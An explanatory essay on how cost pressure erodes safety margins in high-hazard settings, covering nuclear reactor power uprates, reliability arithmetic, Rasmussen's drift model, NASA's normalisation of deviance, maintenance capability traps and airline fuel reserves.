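# How cost pressure erodes safety margins in high-hazard organisations

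## What safety margins are and how they are sized

A safety margin is the gap between the load a system can withstand and the load that people or events put on it. Airlines, power stations and armed forces all keep such margins, and pay for them even when nothing goes wrong. At Unit 1 of the Catawba nuclear station, near Charlotte, North Carolina, part of one margin used to reduce output by about 20 megawatts. The reactor's capacity was 1,167 megawatts until its owner, Duke Energy, satisfied the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it could more accurately measure the flow of feedwater, the water that the plant turns into steam. The NRC then allowed a 1.7% increase, to 1,187 megawatts, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Approves Measurement-Related Uprate at Duke Energy's Catawba Reactor*. Over a full day, 20 megawatts comes to 480 megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $40 each, Duke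 had been forgoing about $19,000 a day, or $7 million a year, to cover possible error in its instruments.

Owners of US reactors must show that the emergency cooling system would keep the fuel within set limits if a break drained coolant from the reactor. From 1974, the rule that most of them followed required them to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the break came, to allow for error in measuring that power. The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) let owners assume less than 102% if they could justify a smaller allowance. A plant that can measure its power to within 0.3% can therefore run at 101.7% of its old limit without exceeding the 102% assumed in the old calculation.

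### Margins, reserves and spares

Load is the demand on a system, and capacity is the most the system can bear before it fails. The safety margin is the difference between them. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Limit State Function* gives the example of a steel rod with a cross-section of 10 square millimetres. Such a rod can bear a pull of 3,500 newtons on average, and the average load on it is 1,500 newtons, so the safety margin is 2,000 newtons.

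Organisations hold margins in several forms. A reserve is a stock held back for the unexpected, such as the fuel an airliner carries beyond what the trip should burn. Once used, that fuel is gone until somebody refills the tanks. Spare capacity is people or equipment that normal work does not need. A maintenance hangar with two more mechanics than an ordinary week requires can absorb a bad week, and both are free again afterwards.

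Redundancy protects against the failure of a part, whereas spare capacity protects against a surge of work. For example, a second pump gives a reactor redundancy if it can cool the reactor on its own. In *System Reliability*, Thoft-Christensen describes how, when one member of a redundant structural frame breaks, the others may be able to take over its share of the load.

Whether a part counts as redundant depends on the load. Suppose one of a plant's two pumps is enough to cool it, and the owner then raises output until the plant needs both on a hot day. The plant now has no redundancy on hot days, although it still has two pumps. Even a true spare gives limited protection, since one flood can disable both pumps (a common-cause failure) and a second checker can lead the first to check less carefully.

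An organisation is high-hazard when one loss of control in its ordinary work can kill many people or do damage on a similar scale. On the evening of 28 November 2004, for example, workers on the Snorre A platform in the North Sea went to check some gas alarms and found the sea "boiling" with gas, according to a 2010 survey of accident theories by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. The drilling crew had lost control of a well, and 261 people were aboard. A platform operator cannot size its safety margins by trial and error, as a restaurant can when it notices within a week that it has too few spare waiters and hires another. Major accidents are too rare for the operator to learn from in this way, and too harmful to accept as a way of learning.

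Cost pressure is any force that rewards spending less money or time. Budget cuts are the obvious form, but a prosperous firm also faces it if a rival is quicker or shareholders expect more from the same plant. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007), written by specialists from 15 countries, describes a decade in which nuclear operators tried to get the most out of existing reactors. It attributes this largely to general economic pressure and the deregulation of electricity markets. Operators raised power, left fuel in the reactor for longer and extended the lives of their plants. Some also gained output through a series of small design changes that nobody had tested individually.

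### How large a margin has to be

Engineers need safety margins because they don't know load or capacity exactly. If they did, they could set capacity only slightly above load. But two rods from the same mill differ in strength, and engineers can only estimate how bad next winter's worst storm will be. For a long time they dealt with this uncertainty through a factor of safety, a ratio of capacity to load that they chose by judgement. Probability theory offers a way to work out how much a given margin reduces the chance of failure.

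Let capacity and load each follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and let them vary independently of each other. The system fails when capacity minus load falls below zero. The difference between two independent normal quantities is itself normal. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the two variances. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the reliability index, β:

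β = (mean capacity − mean load) / √(variance of capacity + variance of load)

Probability of failure = Φ(−β)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. In Duke University's *Uncertainty, Design, and Optimization* (2026), β is the number of standard deviations between the system's average state and the failure boundary. University of British Columbia's *The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024) credits this approach to a 1969 paper by C. A. Cornell.

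If a system has a mean capacity of 100 and a mean load of 70, each with a standard deviation of 10, the average margin is 30, the combined standard deviation is √200, or about 14.1, and β is 2.12. The probability of failure is about 1.7%. If the owner saves money by cutting mean capacity to 90, β drops to 1.41 and the probability of failure rises to about 7.9%. The 10% cut in capacity makes failure more than four times as likely, partly because it removes a third of the margin and partly because the bell curve rises steeply as one moves in from its tail.

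The multiple is larger for a system that starts out safer. The strength of TU Delft's rod has a standard deviation of 350 newtons and its load has one of 300, which puts β at about 4.3 and the probability of failure at roughly 7 in a million. Using 10% less steel raises that probability tenfold, to about 7 in 100,000. The rod is still far safer than the system in the previous example, so a multiple of risk means little without the starting risk.

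The greater the uncertainty, the more capacity a system needs to keep the same chance of failure. If the owner of the first system could reduce both standard deviations from 10 to 6.7, a capacity of 90 would give the same 1.7% chance that a capacity of 100 gave before. Better measurement can reduce only the part of the spread that comes from ignorance, not the part that comes from real variation, such as in the weather.

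The assumption that load and capacity are independent is a strong one. A winter storm that brings more calls for rescue flights may also keep crews at home, so load rises as capacity falls. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two, the 1.7% probability of failure in the example rises to about 4.2%. The bell curve is also an assumption, and it matters most in the far tails, where there are fewest data. Measuring capacity properly means testing many specimens until they break, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency called prohibitively expensive for reactor fuel and containment buildings. β also doesn't show how bad a failure would be. Broccardo and Royset point out that two systems with the same probability of failure can fail in different ways and with very different severity.

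Nuclear engineers therefore usually work with a fixed limit, set well short of the point of damage. For the metal cladding around the fuel in common reactor types, the limit is 1,204 °C, and the owner has to show that the temperature would stay below it in a set of standard accidents. The limit divides the margin into two parts, one between the expected temperature and the limit and the other between the limit and actual damage. The method is practical, but it can miss a shrinking margin, as the OECD task group acknowledged about its own version. If an increase in power raises the peak temperature in some accident from 800 °C to 850 °C, the group's measure of risk does not change, because the probability of exceeding the limit is almost zero both before and after. Some specialists still count those 50 degrees as lost margin.

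The term "safety margin" is now used in AI development too. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, commits signatories that make the most advanced models to set criteria for acceptable risk. Signatories also recognise that assessing and reducing such risk merits significant time and resources. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer has to quantify a safety margin before release, taking into account gaps in its evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and the chance that someone gets round its safeguards. Load and capacity have no agreed unit in AI, and their distributions have not been measured. The formula can show whether a cut raises or lowers the risk, and that the effect may be out of proportion to the saving, but any percentage calculated from it would be invented.

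### Three ways a margin can shrink

People sometimes remove margin that better knowledge has shown to be unnecessary, sometimes knowingly accept more risk in return for something they want, and sometimes lose margin without noticing. The savings may be the same in each case, and all three have happened at US reactors.

The 2000 rule on reactor power was a justified cut to a safety margin, although one of the arguments for it was weak. When the NRC reviewed the record of the 1974 rule, it found no stated reason for the figure of 2%. The old text referred to "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which left open whether the 2% was meant to cover other things too. The commission concluded that it covered only measurement error. That is an inference about what the drafters intended 26 years earlier, and it would be a weak basis on its own. The commission's better argument was that experiments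 since 1974 suggested the rest of the calculation overstated peak fuel temperature by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit, whereas a 1% change in power moved it by about 15.

If one applicant can justify a change by pointing to slack elsewhere, the next can too. The OECD task group warned that several changes to one plant can have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, even while the plant still meets every rule. It was also wary of claims that modern calculation methods "liberate" margin. The new methods gave a more realistic estimate, but operators used the difference to increase output, which left the plant closer to its limits than before.

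A second NRC notice, published on the same day in June 2000, gives an example of accepted risk. It set the starting date for a requirement that plant owners assess and manage the added risk before they carry out maintenance. An owner who takes a pump out of service for repair knowingly accepts less protection for a while in exchange for a pump in better condition. In the worked example, the risk would be accepted if a manager saw both figures and approved 7.9%. It would count as accepted because someone decided to take it, even if others thought the decision wrong and the people who would be hurt had no say in it.

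The Byron and Braidwood nuclear plants in Illinois lost some of their safety margin without anyone noticing. In 1999 the operator fitted ultrasonic meters to correct the readings of older flow meters, which can foul with use and reduce a plant's output. Users thought the ultrasonic meters were more precise. According to the NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), tests in 2003 showed that they were erring in the unsafe direction and could let the reactors run above their licensed power, and the operator began taking them out of service that August. An NRC event notice gave the possible excess at Byron Unit 2 as about 0.6%.

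NRC staff counted six nuclear plants that had exceeded their power limits because of this make of meter, and judged the matter to be "of limited safety concern" in their 2007 *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment*. But the operator may have had less margin than it believed for up to four years, and the meter it relied on to reveal this was the source of the error.

The same meter nearly made a justified cut in margin at the Fort Calhoun plant larger than anyone realised. In January 2004 the NRC relied on the meter when it let the plant raise its limit from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts of heat. Westinghouse, which sold the meter, then warned the owner of possible inaccuracies, and in May the owner had the old limit restored before using any of the increase, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The traditional calculation for a 1,500-megawatt reactor assumes it runs at 102%, or 1,530 megawatts.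 A reactor licensed for 1,524 that overshot by 0.6%, the estimate for Byron, would have run at about 1,533, above the assumed level. Under the old limit, the same error would have used up less than a third of the 2% allowance.

Classifying a real case requires evidence of who knew what, and when. A measurement made before the cut, and checked by someone who would not gain from the cut, points to trimming. A signed assessment of the higher risk points to acceptance. If the files contain neither, and the missing margin is discovered only through an inspection or an accident, the loss probably went unnoticed. Many cases are mixed. A manager may carefully approve one small cut without knowing about the ten before it. This is one way people can take part in drift, the gradual movement of everyday practice towards the limit of safe operation, without noticing it.

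## Why cost pressure wears margins down

Many later safety researchers start from the explanation of drift in Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, began with safety systems for hazardous plants, but accident records led him to study operators, work planners, and eventually the managers and lawmakers above them. He thought it was a mistake to explain accidents by listing human errors, because people at work depart from written procedures all the time. Civil servants can even disrupt work without striking by following every rule. An investigator who looks for a broken rule after an accident will therefore nearly always find one, but may learn little about why the work had become so dangerous.

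### Three boundaries and two pressures

Any job leaves people some freedom in how they do it. Rasmussen pictured all the possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money at one, and the workload exceeds what staff will accept at another. The third is the safety limit, which he called the "boundary of functionally acceptable performance".

The way people work varies from day to day because someone falls ill, a part arrives late or a colleague tries a quicker method. Rasmussen compared this variation to the random movement of gas molecules. By itself it would not move the work in any particular direction. But managers press for cheaper methods, which move the work away from bankruptcy, and workers favour easier ones, which move it away from overload. Together, these pressures move the work towards the safety limit. If people cross that limit and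 cannot go back, an accident may follow.

Suppose four mechanics take six hours to inspect the seals on a plant's pumps. One busy day, three of them finish in four hours by skipping the seals that looked sound last month. Nothing leaks, the manager saves 12 hours of labour, and the mechanics go home on time. If a seal had failed that afternoon, they would have gone back to the full inspection. Because none did, the short inspection soon becomes normal.

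People rarely know exactly where the safety limit lies, so Rasmussen drew a second line short of it to mark where they believe it is. The distance between the two lines is their margin for error. A safety campaign can move the work back from the limit, but he expected the effect to last only as long as the campaign, because the pressure to save money and effort continues.

*Transgressing the boundaries* (Surfing Complexity, 2021) explains how David Woods, another safety researcher, describes the limits differently. Woods starts from an aircraft's flight envelope, which has a stall speed, a top speed and a maximum altitude, and treats an organisation as having several similar limits. In his account, cost pressure also makes an organisation brittle, so it copes badly near a limit. If the manager dismisses the fourth mechanic after the short inspection, the next leak will take longer to contain,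 even if the inspection brought the plant no closer to one.

### How redundancy hides a loss

High-hazard organisations seldom depend on a single safeguard, which Rasmussen thought made drift harder to see. When one safeguard lapses, the others still work and nothing visible happens. Suppose one maintenance job in 50 leaves a dangerous fault, and two inspectors check every job, each missing one fault in 100. If their mistakes are independent, a fault gets past both once in 500,000 jobs. At 500 jobs a year, that is once in 1,000 years. If one inspector starts signing without looking, a fault gets past once in ten years, and the plant will still probably get through the next five years without an accident.

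A careful manager might notice if the first inspector stopped looking, because the second, who used to find about one fault in ten years, would now find ten a year. But if the second inspector stopped instead, the first would go on finding ten a year and the records would look normal.

Whether one person's shortcut is safe therefore depends on what other people are doing, which that person may not know. One inspector can skip the check for years without harm as long as the other still does it. If both skip it, ten faults a year get through.

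Rasmussen illustrated this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. His chart of the accident includes decisions about the ship's stability, the design of the berths, passenger numbers, lorry loads, time pressure and the crew's working patterns. People in different departments and firms made these decisions at different times. Each was trying to keep costs down, and none could see how all the decisions would combine. Rasmussen argued that in such a situation, preventing the final mistake would only have delayed the accident until another mistake triggered it. This is a strong claim and hard to check, because we can't observe what would have happened if the ferry had sailed with its doors shut.

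### What uneventful years can show

A manager who makes a cut sees the saving at once, but usually cannot see the lost margin. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, calls this a feedback imbalance. An airline can measure an early arrival, but has no comparable figure for the safety it gave up to achieve it. If the aircraft lands safely, people conclude that the decision was safe.

Simple arithmetic shows how weak that conclusion is. If each trial carries the same probability p of an accident, independently of the others, then the probability of n trials without one is (1 − p)^n. The highest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of such a record is the value of p for which

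(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. This gives

p ≈ 3/n

A hundred trials without an accident therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only an accident risk above about 3% per trial. The US space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. On their own, those 24 flights were compatible with a risk as high as 12% per flight. A plant would need about 3,000 years without an accident to show from its record alone that its yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000.

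The accident record is also a poor way to detect a change in risk. Suppose a cut raises a plant's yearly accident risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The probability of ten years without an accident is 0.99 at the old risk and 0.95 at the new one. A manager who initially saw a 50% chance that the cut had raised the risk this much, and a 50% chance that it had no effect, should still put the chance of the increase at 49% after ten years without an accident. Most managers would probably be much more reassured than this small change justifies.

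Pooling records across an industry helps somewhat. Together, a hundred plants need only six years to accumulate the 600 accident-free years that would show the annual risk is below 1 in 200. But the plants would have to be similar and to have made the same cut, and if the annual risk were 1 in 200, they should expect about three accidents in that time.

Now suppose an accident costs $2 billion and the cut saves $5 million a year. The added risk of 4 in 1,000 a year costs $8 million on average, so the cut loses $3 million a year on average. Yet out of 100 plants that make it, about 95 will go ten years without an accident and save $50 million each. Managers at those plants will not learn from their own experience that they chose badly.

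### How success changes the standard

Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argue in *Challenger* that repeated success changes people's beliefs about the chances of future success. Engineers and managers have different responsibilities and partly inconsistent goals, and both try to learn from experience. Starbuck and Milliken call the result fine-tuning, a series of adjustments that makes success less likely and continues until something serious fails.

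Suppose a plant starts with a yearly accident risk of 1 in 1,000, and after each quiet year its managers make a cut that raises the risk by the same proportion, a quarter. After ten years the risk is more than nine times what it was, but 97% of plants like this will have had no accident. By the end of the 23rd year about half of them will have had one, and the risk in that year alone is around 14%.

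In the example, only an accident would stop the managers. In practice, they could often learn much sooner from other warnings, such as worn parts and near misses. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people at NASA, the US space agency, came to accept such warnings. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) summarises her theory. When people depart from a norm and no harm follows, they gradually come to accept the departure. It then becomes the new norm, from which they can depart a little further.

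Vaughan developed the theory from the *Challenger* accident. The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from escaping between their segments. Engineers had found erosion on these seals after 5 of the first 14 flights and 9 of the last 10 before the accident. NASA classed the seals as parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill its crew. This should have held up launches, but managers repeatedly issued waivers that let them go ahead. A booster manager later explained that because the erosion was accepted and expected, it was "no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight".

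Some officials even found the damage reassuring. On earlier flights the erosion had gone no deeper than a third of the seal's radius, and experiments suggested that a seal would fail only after losing a full radius, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning. The design did not allow for any erosion, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong and could not be evidence of safety. The officials had compared past loads with capacity without understanding what caused the load or how much it might vary.

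The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster contractor worried that the seals would not work in the cold. The forecast was −1 °C, and they did not have enough data to judge the seals below 12 °C. They were asked for proof of the danger, and the leadership did not accept the missing data as a reason to wait. NASA also had little numerical risk analysis. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, the agency preferred to seek reliability through design, and a bad early experience with numerical analysis had strengthened that preference.

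The shuttle programme provides some evidence beyond the seals. Sedlar and colleagues describe a study in which Dillon and three colleagues counted the anomalies that NASA reported on shuttle missions. The number fell in the years before *Challenger*, and again before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. Dillon's team thought that people had probably stopped reporting familiar problems. The number could also have fallen because engineers had fixed the faults, but the fault that destroyed *Columbia* was still there. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and months before the accident NASA had moved the problem to a less serious category.

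Dekker brings these ideas together under the name "drift into failure". He argues that a decision that looks reckless in an accident report was usually a small step from earlier practice, taken by people doing normal work. His main case is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after the airline had spent years lengthening its maintenance intervals. Dekker also thinks incident reports are a poor guide to drift, because staff report departures from the current norm and no longer notice how far that norm has moved from the original. He claims that in very safe industries, such as Western airlines, accidents follow normal work rather than a series of incidents. The shuttle, by contrast, was never that safe, and its engineers had years of written evidence of damage.

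### Cuts that lead to further cuts

In the fine-tuning example, the risk rose only because managers kept making new cuts. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, management researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a process called the capability trap that can continue after a single cut. An organisation cuts maintenance to save time or money, its machines break down more often, and the repairs then take up the time left for maintenance.

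Suppose a plant's maintenance crew has 400 hours a week. It spends 240 of them repairing 12 breakdowns, at 20 hours each, and the other 160 on preventive work, which is just enough to keep breakdowns at 12 a week. The manager then removes one mechanic, which leaves the crew with 40 fewer hours. The crew still has to repair every breakdown, so those hours must come out of preventive work. Assume that each weekly loss of 40 hours of preventive work adds one breakdown a week in the next quarter.

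| Quarter after the cut | Breakdowns a week | Hours needed for repairs | Hours left for preventive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 240 | 120 |
| 2 | 13 | 260 | 100 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 290 | 70 |
| 4 | 16.75 | 335 | 25 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

In the first quarter the manager sees a lower wage bill and no more breakdowns than before. By the fifth the crew cannot even keep up with repairs. Rehiring the mechanic in the third quarter would not reverse the process, because the crew would have 110 hours for preventive work, still 50 too few, and breakdowns would keep rising. To recover, the plant needs more mechanics than it started with, or a period of lower output in which the crew can catch up. Either will make its results look worse for a while. The example uses invented numbers, and real machines don't wear out so regularly, but it shows why undoing a cut can cost more than the cut saved.

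The capability trap produces a growing repair log, which a manager can read well before an accident. It explains less about idle safeguards, because a standby pump that nobody starts can deteriorate for years without adding an entry to the log.

*A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (Marais, 2005) puts more weight on time horizons. Managers measure performance over the short term, but the benefits of safety work emerge over the long term, often only as accidents that did not happen. Marais compares organisations by efficiency, which is how well they meet short-term goals, and thoroughness, which for safety is how many kinds of safety activity they carry out and how often. Once organisations have removed any waste, they can increase one only by reducing the other, unless their resources or design change. Tight budgets and performance targets push them towards efficiency. Accidents and regulators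 push them back towards thoroughness, but memories of accidents fade, and regulatory pressure may also fade between inspections.

As years pass without a failure, even a regulator may come to trust the operator more and agree to relax some of the precautions that had kept failures rare.

Marais argues that safety and performance conflict less over a longer horizon, because investment in safety eventually pays off. This is true only if the people who make a cut also bear the cost of an accident. In the earlier example, the cut saved $5 million a year and added $8 million a year in expected losses. A patient owner who had to pay for the whole accident would refuse it. But if the company is worth only $500 million and its owners cannot lose more than that, their share of the added loss is only $2 million a year. For them the cut pays over any horizon, and other people bear most of the cost.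 The manager who approves it may have even less to lose, because someone who stays in the job for three years after the cut has only about a 1.5% chance of an accident in that time.

Modellers have also turned Rasmussen's diagram into a computer simulation. In a variety of scenarios, pressure for better performance shifted what the simulated organisation treated as acceptable until it was working at very high risk of a catastrophe, as Rasmussen had described. The safety researcher Richard Cook called this "flirting with the margin". According to *everybody flirts* (2019), a blogger's account of one of Cook's talks, people reason that there has been no accident lately, so they may be too cautious and can use some of the spare capacity.

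An organisation in this position may look stable. *Going Solid*, a paper on patient safety that uses Rasmussen's model, defines stability by how little the way of working varies, not by how close it is to the limit. A hospital whose beds are full every day could count as stable by this definition.

The modellers built in the pressures that cause drift, so it is unsurprising that the simulation drifted. Their runs show that Rasmussen's account is coherent and offer a way to try out remedies, but they do not show that real organisations face pressures of that strength. Other simulations start from a known disaster, so their modellers can choose causes that lead to it. *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems* reports a search that found seven simulation models of safety, including one of the 1992 explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia.

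### How well the theory stands up

Most of the evidence for drift comes from accidents. Rasmussen cited court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as evidence that organisations had migrated towards disaster under cost pressure. To learn whether cost cuts made accidents more likely, investigators would also need to know how common cuts were at firms that had no accidents. If 90% of the firms in an industry cut their costs and this had no effect on safety, investigators would still find recent cuts at about 90% of the firms that had accidents.

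Many organisations under pressure do not fail, but this is weak evidence against the theory, because a cut can make accidents much more likely and still leave them uncommon. Over ten years, 100 plants that make the cut in the earlier example should have about five accidents, five times as many as 100 plants that don't. An investigator who visited all six accident sites would find a cut at five of them, and might well think that the accidents had been predictable. But a forecaster who had predicted an accident at every plant that made the cut would have been wrong about 95 of the 100.

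Research on normalisation of deviance has relied heavily on cases and concepts too. Sedlar and colleagues found 33 papers that applied the idea to high-risk industries. They described this literature as mostly conceptual, and did not score the papers for quality because the usual scoring tools are meant for empirical studies. They call their own framework preliminary. Marais finds the idea useful for insight but significantly limited as a basis for assessing risk.

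Researchers rarely measure where the safety limit is. An observer can see that the pump inspection has become shorter, but not whether the plant is closer to an accident, because the mechanics may have dropped a useless step. Anyone who calls the change "drift" is assuming something about where the limit is. The history of reactor power limits shows that an old allowance can be larger than necessary.

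This problem arises even in software, where engineers record a great deal about their work. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, points out that many of the most useful signals, such as effort and remaining margin, are shares of a total, so ordinary anomaly detection can fail to distinguish a safe trade-off from a build-up of risk. For example, if a team spends 20 of its 100 weekly hours on testing and then grows to 125 hours without adding any testing, the share falls from 20% to 16%. Whether the same amount of testing is still enough depends on what the rest of the team is producing. Software components also change so often that a monitoring model may be out of date before the rare event it was built to detect occurs. Krasnovsky proposes a way around these difficulties, but a method of this kind still has to be shown to warn of real failures.

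Defenders of the theory can point out that some of the evidence doesn't depend on hindsight, because NASA's engineers recorded the damage to the seals and its managers signed the waivers before *Challenger* was lost. Hindsight may still affect how investigators interpret the waivers.

Defenders can also reply that regulators, professional pride and the memory of past accidents push organisations back from the limit, which would explain why so many stay safe. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If defenders treat every firm that drifts as confirmation, and explain every firm that doesn't by strong enough counter-pressure, no outcome could count against the theory. To test it, researchers would have to measure the pressures in advance and predict which firms will drift.

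Rasmussen's account leads to testable predictions. Margins should shrink faster where budgets are tighter and where no instrument shows people the limit. After an accident, the cuts should stop for a while, then resume as memories fade. A researcher could test this by choosing a set of organisations in advance and tracking margins such as fuel, staffing and test intervals in all of them, whether or not they fail. This could show whether margins shrink under pressure even if no accident occurred. Working out how much the shrinkage matters would require accident records or some measurement of where the limit lies.

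## Fuel reserves on airliners

Airliners almost always land with fuel they did not need. This margin is easier to study than most because it is measured in standard units, the law sets a minimum for it, and the crew can read it from a gauge. Airlines have a daily reason to reduce it, since the weight of extra fuel makes an aircraft burn more.

### How a flight's fuel is built up

An airline plans the fuel for a flight in layers. Taxi fuel gets the aircraft to the runway, and trip fuel takes it from take-off to landing at its destination. Contingency fuel covers unexpected conditions on the way, such as a stronger headwind or a lower altitude than planned. Alternate fuel takes the aircraft to another airport if it cannot land at its destination. The final reserve is enough for about 30 more minutes of flying, and the crew should still have it when they land. Malta Air, a Ryanair subsidiary,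 plans its fuel this way, according to Dagens PS's *Ryanair-plan landade med nästan tomma tankar efter kommunikationsmiss*. The captain can then add more, for example because of a poor forecast.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sets the international minimum for fuel reserves. A jet must carry contingency fuel equal to at least 5% of its trip fuel or enough for five minutes of holding (circling while it waits to land), whichever is greater. Its final reserve must last 30 minutes at holding speed, 1,500 feet above the airport. The EU's basic rules use the same figures, but also let an airline carry 3% for contingencies if there is a suitable airport along the route, or set the amount from its own flight records.

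The table shows the fuel for a three-hour flight in a Boeing 737-800. The final reserve comes from LBC's *Ryanair plane narrowly escaped disaster after landing with just three minutes left*, about a flight in October 2025. The other amounts are round assumptions based on a burn rate of 2,400 kg an hour.

| Layer | How the airline sets it | Kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Usual time on the ground | 200 |
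| Trip | 3 hours at 2,400 kg an hour | 7,200 |
| Contingency | 5% of trip fuel | 360 |
| Alternate | 30 minutes to another airport | 1,200 |
| Final reserve | 30 minutes of holding | 1,101 |
| **Legal minimum** | | **10,061** |
| Extra | Captain's choice | 500 |
| **Total loaded** | | **10,561** |

If the captain adds no extra fuel and the flight goes exactly to plan, the aircraft lands with 2,661 kg, enough to hold for a little over 70 minutes.

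US law instead requires an airline on a domestic flight to load enough fuel to reach the destination, go on to an alternate if the forecast calls for one, and then fly for 45 minutes at normal cruising consumption. The airline does not have to add a percentage for contingencies. For the flight in the table, the 45-minute reserve is 1,800 kg, compared with 1,461 kg for contingency fuel and final reserve under the ICAO minimum. On international flights, US airlines must carry fuel for an extra 10% of the flight time plus 30 minutes of holding, or about 1,820 kg for the same flight, unless the regulator approves less.

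### What it costs to carry fuel

In level flight, an aircraft's engines have to balance its drag, and drag rises with weight. Assume, as round figures for a modern jet, that the wings produce 17 kg of lift for each kilogram of drag, and that the engines burn 0.6 kg of fuel an hour for each kilogram of thrust. Each extra tonne then costs

1,000 ÷ 17 × 0.6 ≈ 35 kg of fuel an hour

which is about 3.5% of the added weight. A captain who leaves one tonne behind on a three-hour flight therefore saves about 100 kg. At an assumed price of $800 a tonne, that is worth $80, and it avoids about 320 kg of carbon dioxide. On a ten-hour flight the saving is close to 300 kg, because the aircraft would burn almost a third of the extra tonne just to carry it.

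Carrying an extra tonne of fuel on a three-hour flight costs only $80, but an airline with 500,000 such flights a year would save $40 million by leaving it off all of them. If a diversion costs the airline $20,000, the extra tonne pays for itself only when it prevents at least one diversion in 250 flights. It prevents far fewer than that on clear days, but in a storm it may save many times its cost. An airline therefore has a good reason to find out which flights need the extra fuel and to stop loading it on the rest.

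### How the buffer shrinks

Airlines can set statistical contingency fuel from their records of a route instead of using a fixed percentage. For example, an airline might compare planned and actual trip fuel on 1,000 flights over a three-hour route and find that the difference averages zero and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 120 kg. The usual 5% of trip fuel, or 360 kg, is three standard deviations, enough for about 999 flights in 1,000. The airline would need only about 280 kg to cover 99% of flights and 154 kg to cover 90%, although the five-minute minimum would raise the 90% figure to 184 kg. European guidance has used both levels, with 90% only for flights that have good options on arrival.

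Using the 99% figure reduces the fuel carried on each flight by 80 kg, which saves about 8 kg of fuel burned, or roughly $3 million a year over 500,000 flights. If the standard deviation in the records had been 200 kg, the same method would have required 465 kg, more than the fixed percentage provides. The best argument for planning from data is that a flat 5% is too much on some routes and too little on others, and an airline can only tell which from the records. EU rules require an airline that departs from the standard amounts to monitor the results and show that its flights are at least as safe as before.

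But a 99% figure would be the same whether the worst ten flights in a thousand burned 300 kg more fuel than planned or 3,000 kg more. Supporters of the method can reply that contingency fuel was never meant for such days, which is why the captain may add extra. That reply is sound as long as captains feel free to add it.

Some airlines compare their pilots' fuel use and circulate the results as a league table. A captain who adds a tonne on each of 20 stormy days a year burns about two extra tonnes a year carrying it. The table includes this extra burn but not the diversions that the added fuel prevented. Pilots who often fly to windy airports will also look wasteful unless the airline adjusts for route and weather. A captain may ignore the ranking, and a fair comparison can reveal fuel loaded purely out of habit. But if the table discourages extra fuel in general, the few flights that need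 it will also carry less. An airline that also trims contingency fuel relies on captains to judge when to add more, then penalises them in the ranking when they do.

The legal minimum fuel load can also become the amount that airlines plan to carry. If the planning software proposes exactly that amount and the captain must justify anything above it, most flights will leave with the minimum or a little more. These flights break no rules, and nearly all of them will land normally. Planners can then use their records to argue that the remaining extra fuel was unnecessary too.

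A published delay estimate can also leave a crew short of fuel. ATSB's *Fuel Mayday declaration involving Boeing 737-838, VH-VZO* (2023) describes a Qantas flight from Brisbane to Perth in July 2022. Near Perth, controllers told the crew to expect longer delays than the official estimate. The crew did not have enough fuel to wait that long and declared an emergency. Controllers gave them priority, and they landed with the final reserve intact.

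### Low-fuel declarations at Newark

Pilots who are short of fuel in the United States can declare either "minimum fuel" or an emergency. They declare minimum fuel to tell controllers that the aircraft can accept little or no delay, but only an emergency declaration gives it priority. The pilots of Avianca Flight 52 never declared an emergency before the aircraft ran out of fuel on its way to Kennedy airport in New York in January 1990, and 73 people died.

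The two kinds of low-fuel declaration at Newark rose from a combined 44 in 2005 to 151 in 2007. After a US senator asked for an explanation, the Transportation Department's internal watchdog reviewed the records (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2008).

Some of the increase may have come from better record-keeping. Controllers did not have to log minimum-fuel declarations, but in 2007 the manager of the Newark tower noticed more of them and asked supervisors to make sure they were logged. The number logged rose from 48 in 2006 to 134 in 2007. The figures for emergencies are more reliable because controllers had always had to record them. Emergencies rose from 6 in 2005 to 24 in 2006, then fell to 17 in 2007. Kennedy and LaGuardia, which share the same crowded airspace, had only 15 and 13 declarations in 2007, counting both kinds together, and their tower managers had seen no increase.

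About two-thirds of the 2007 declarations at Newark came from international flights. Continental Airlines made 96 of the 151 declarations, or 64%, which was less than its 70% share of flights into the airport. But its total had grown fivefold in two years, while the other airlines' total had roughly doubled.

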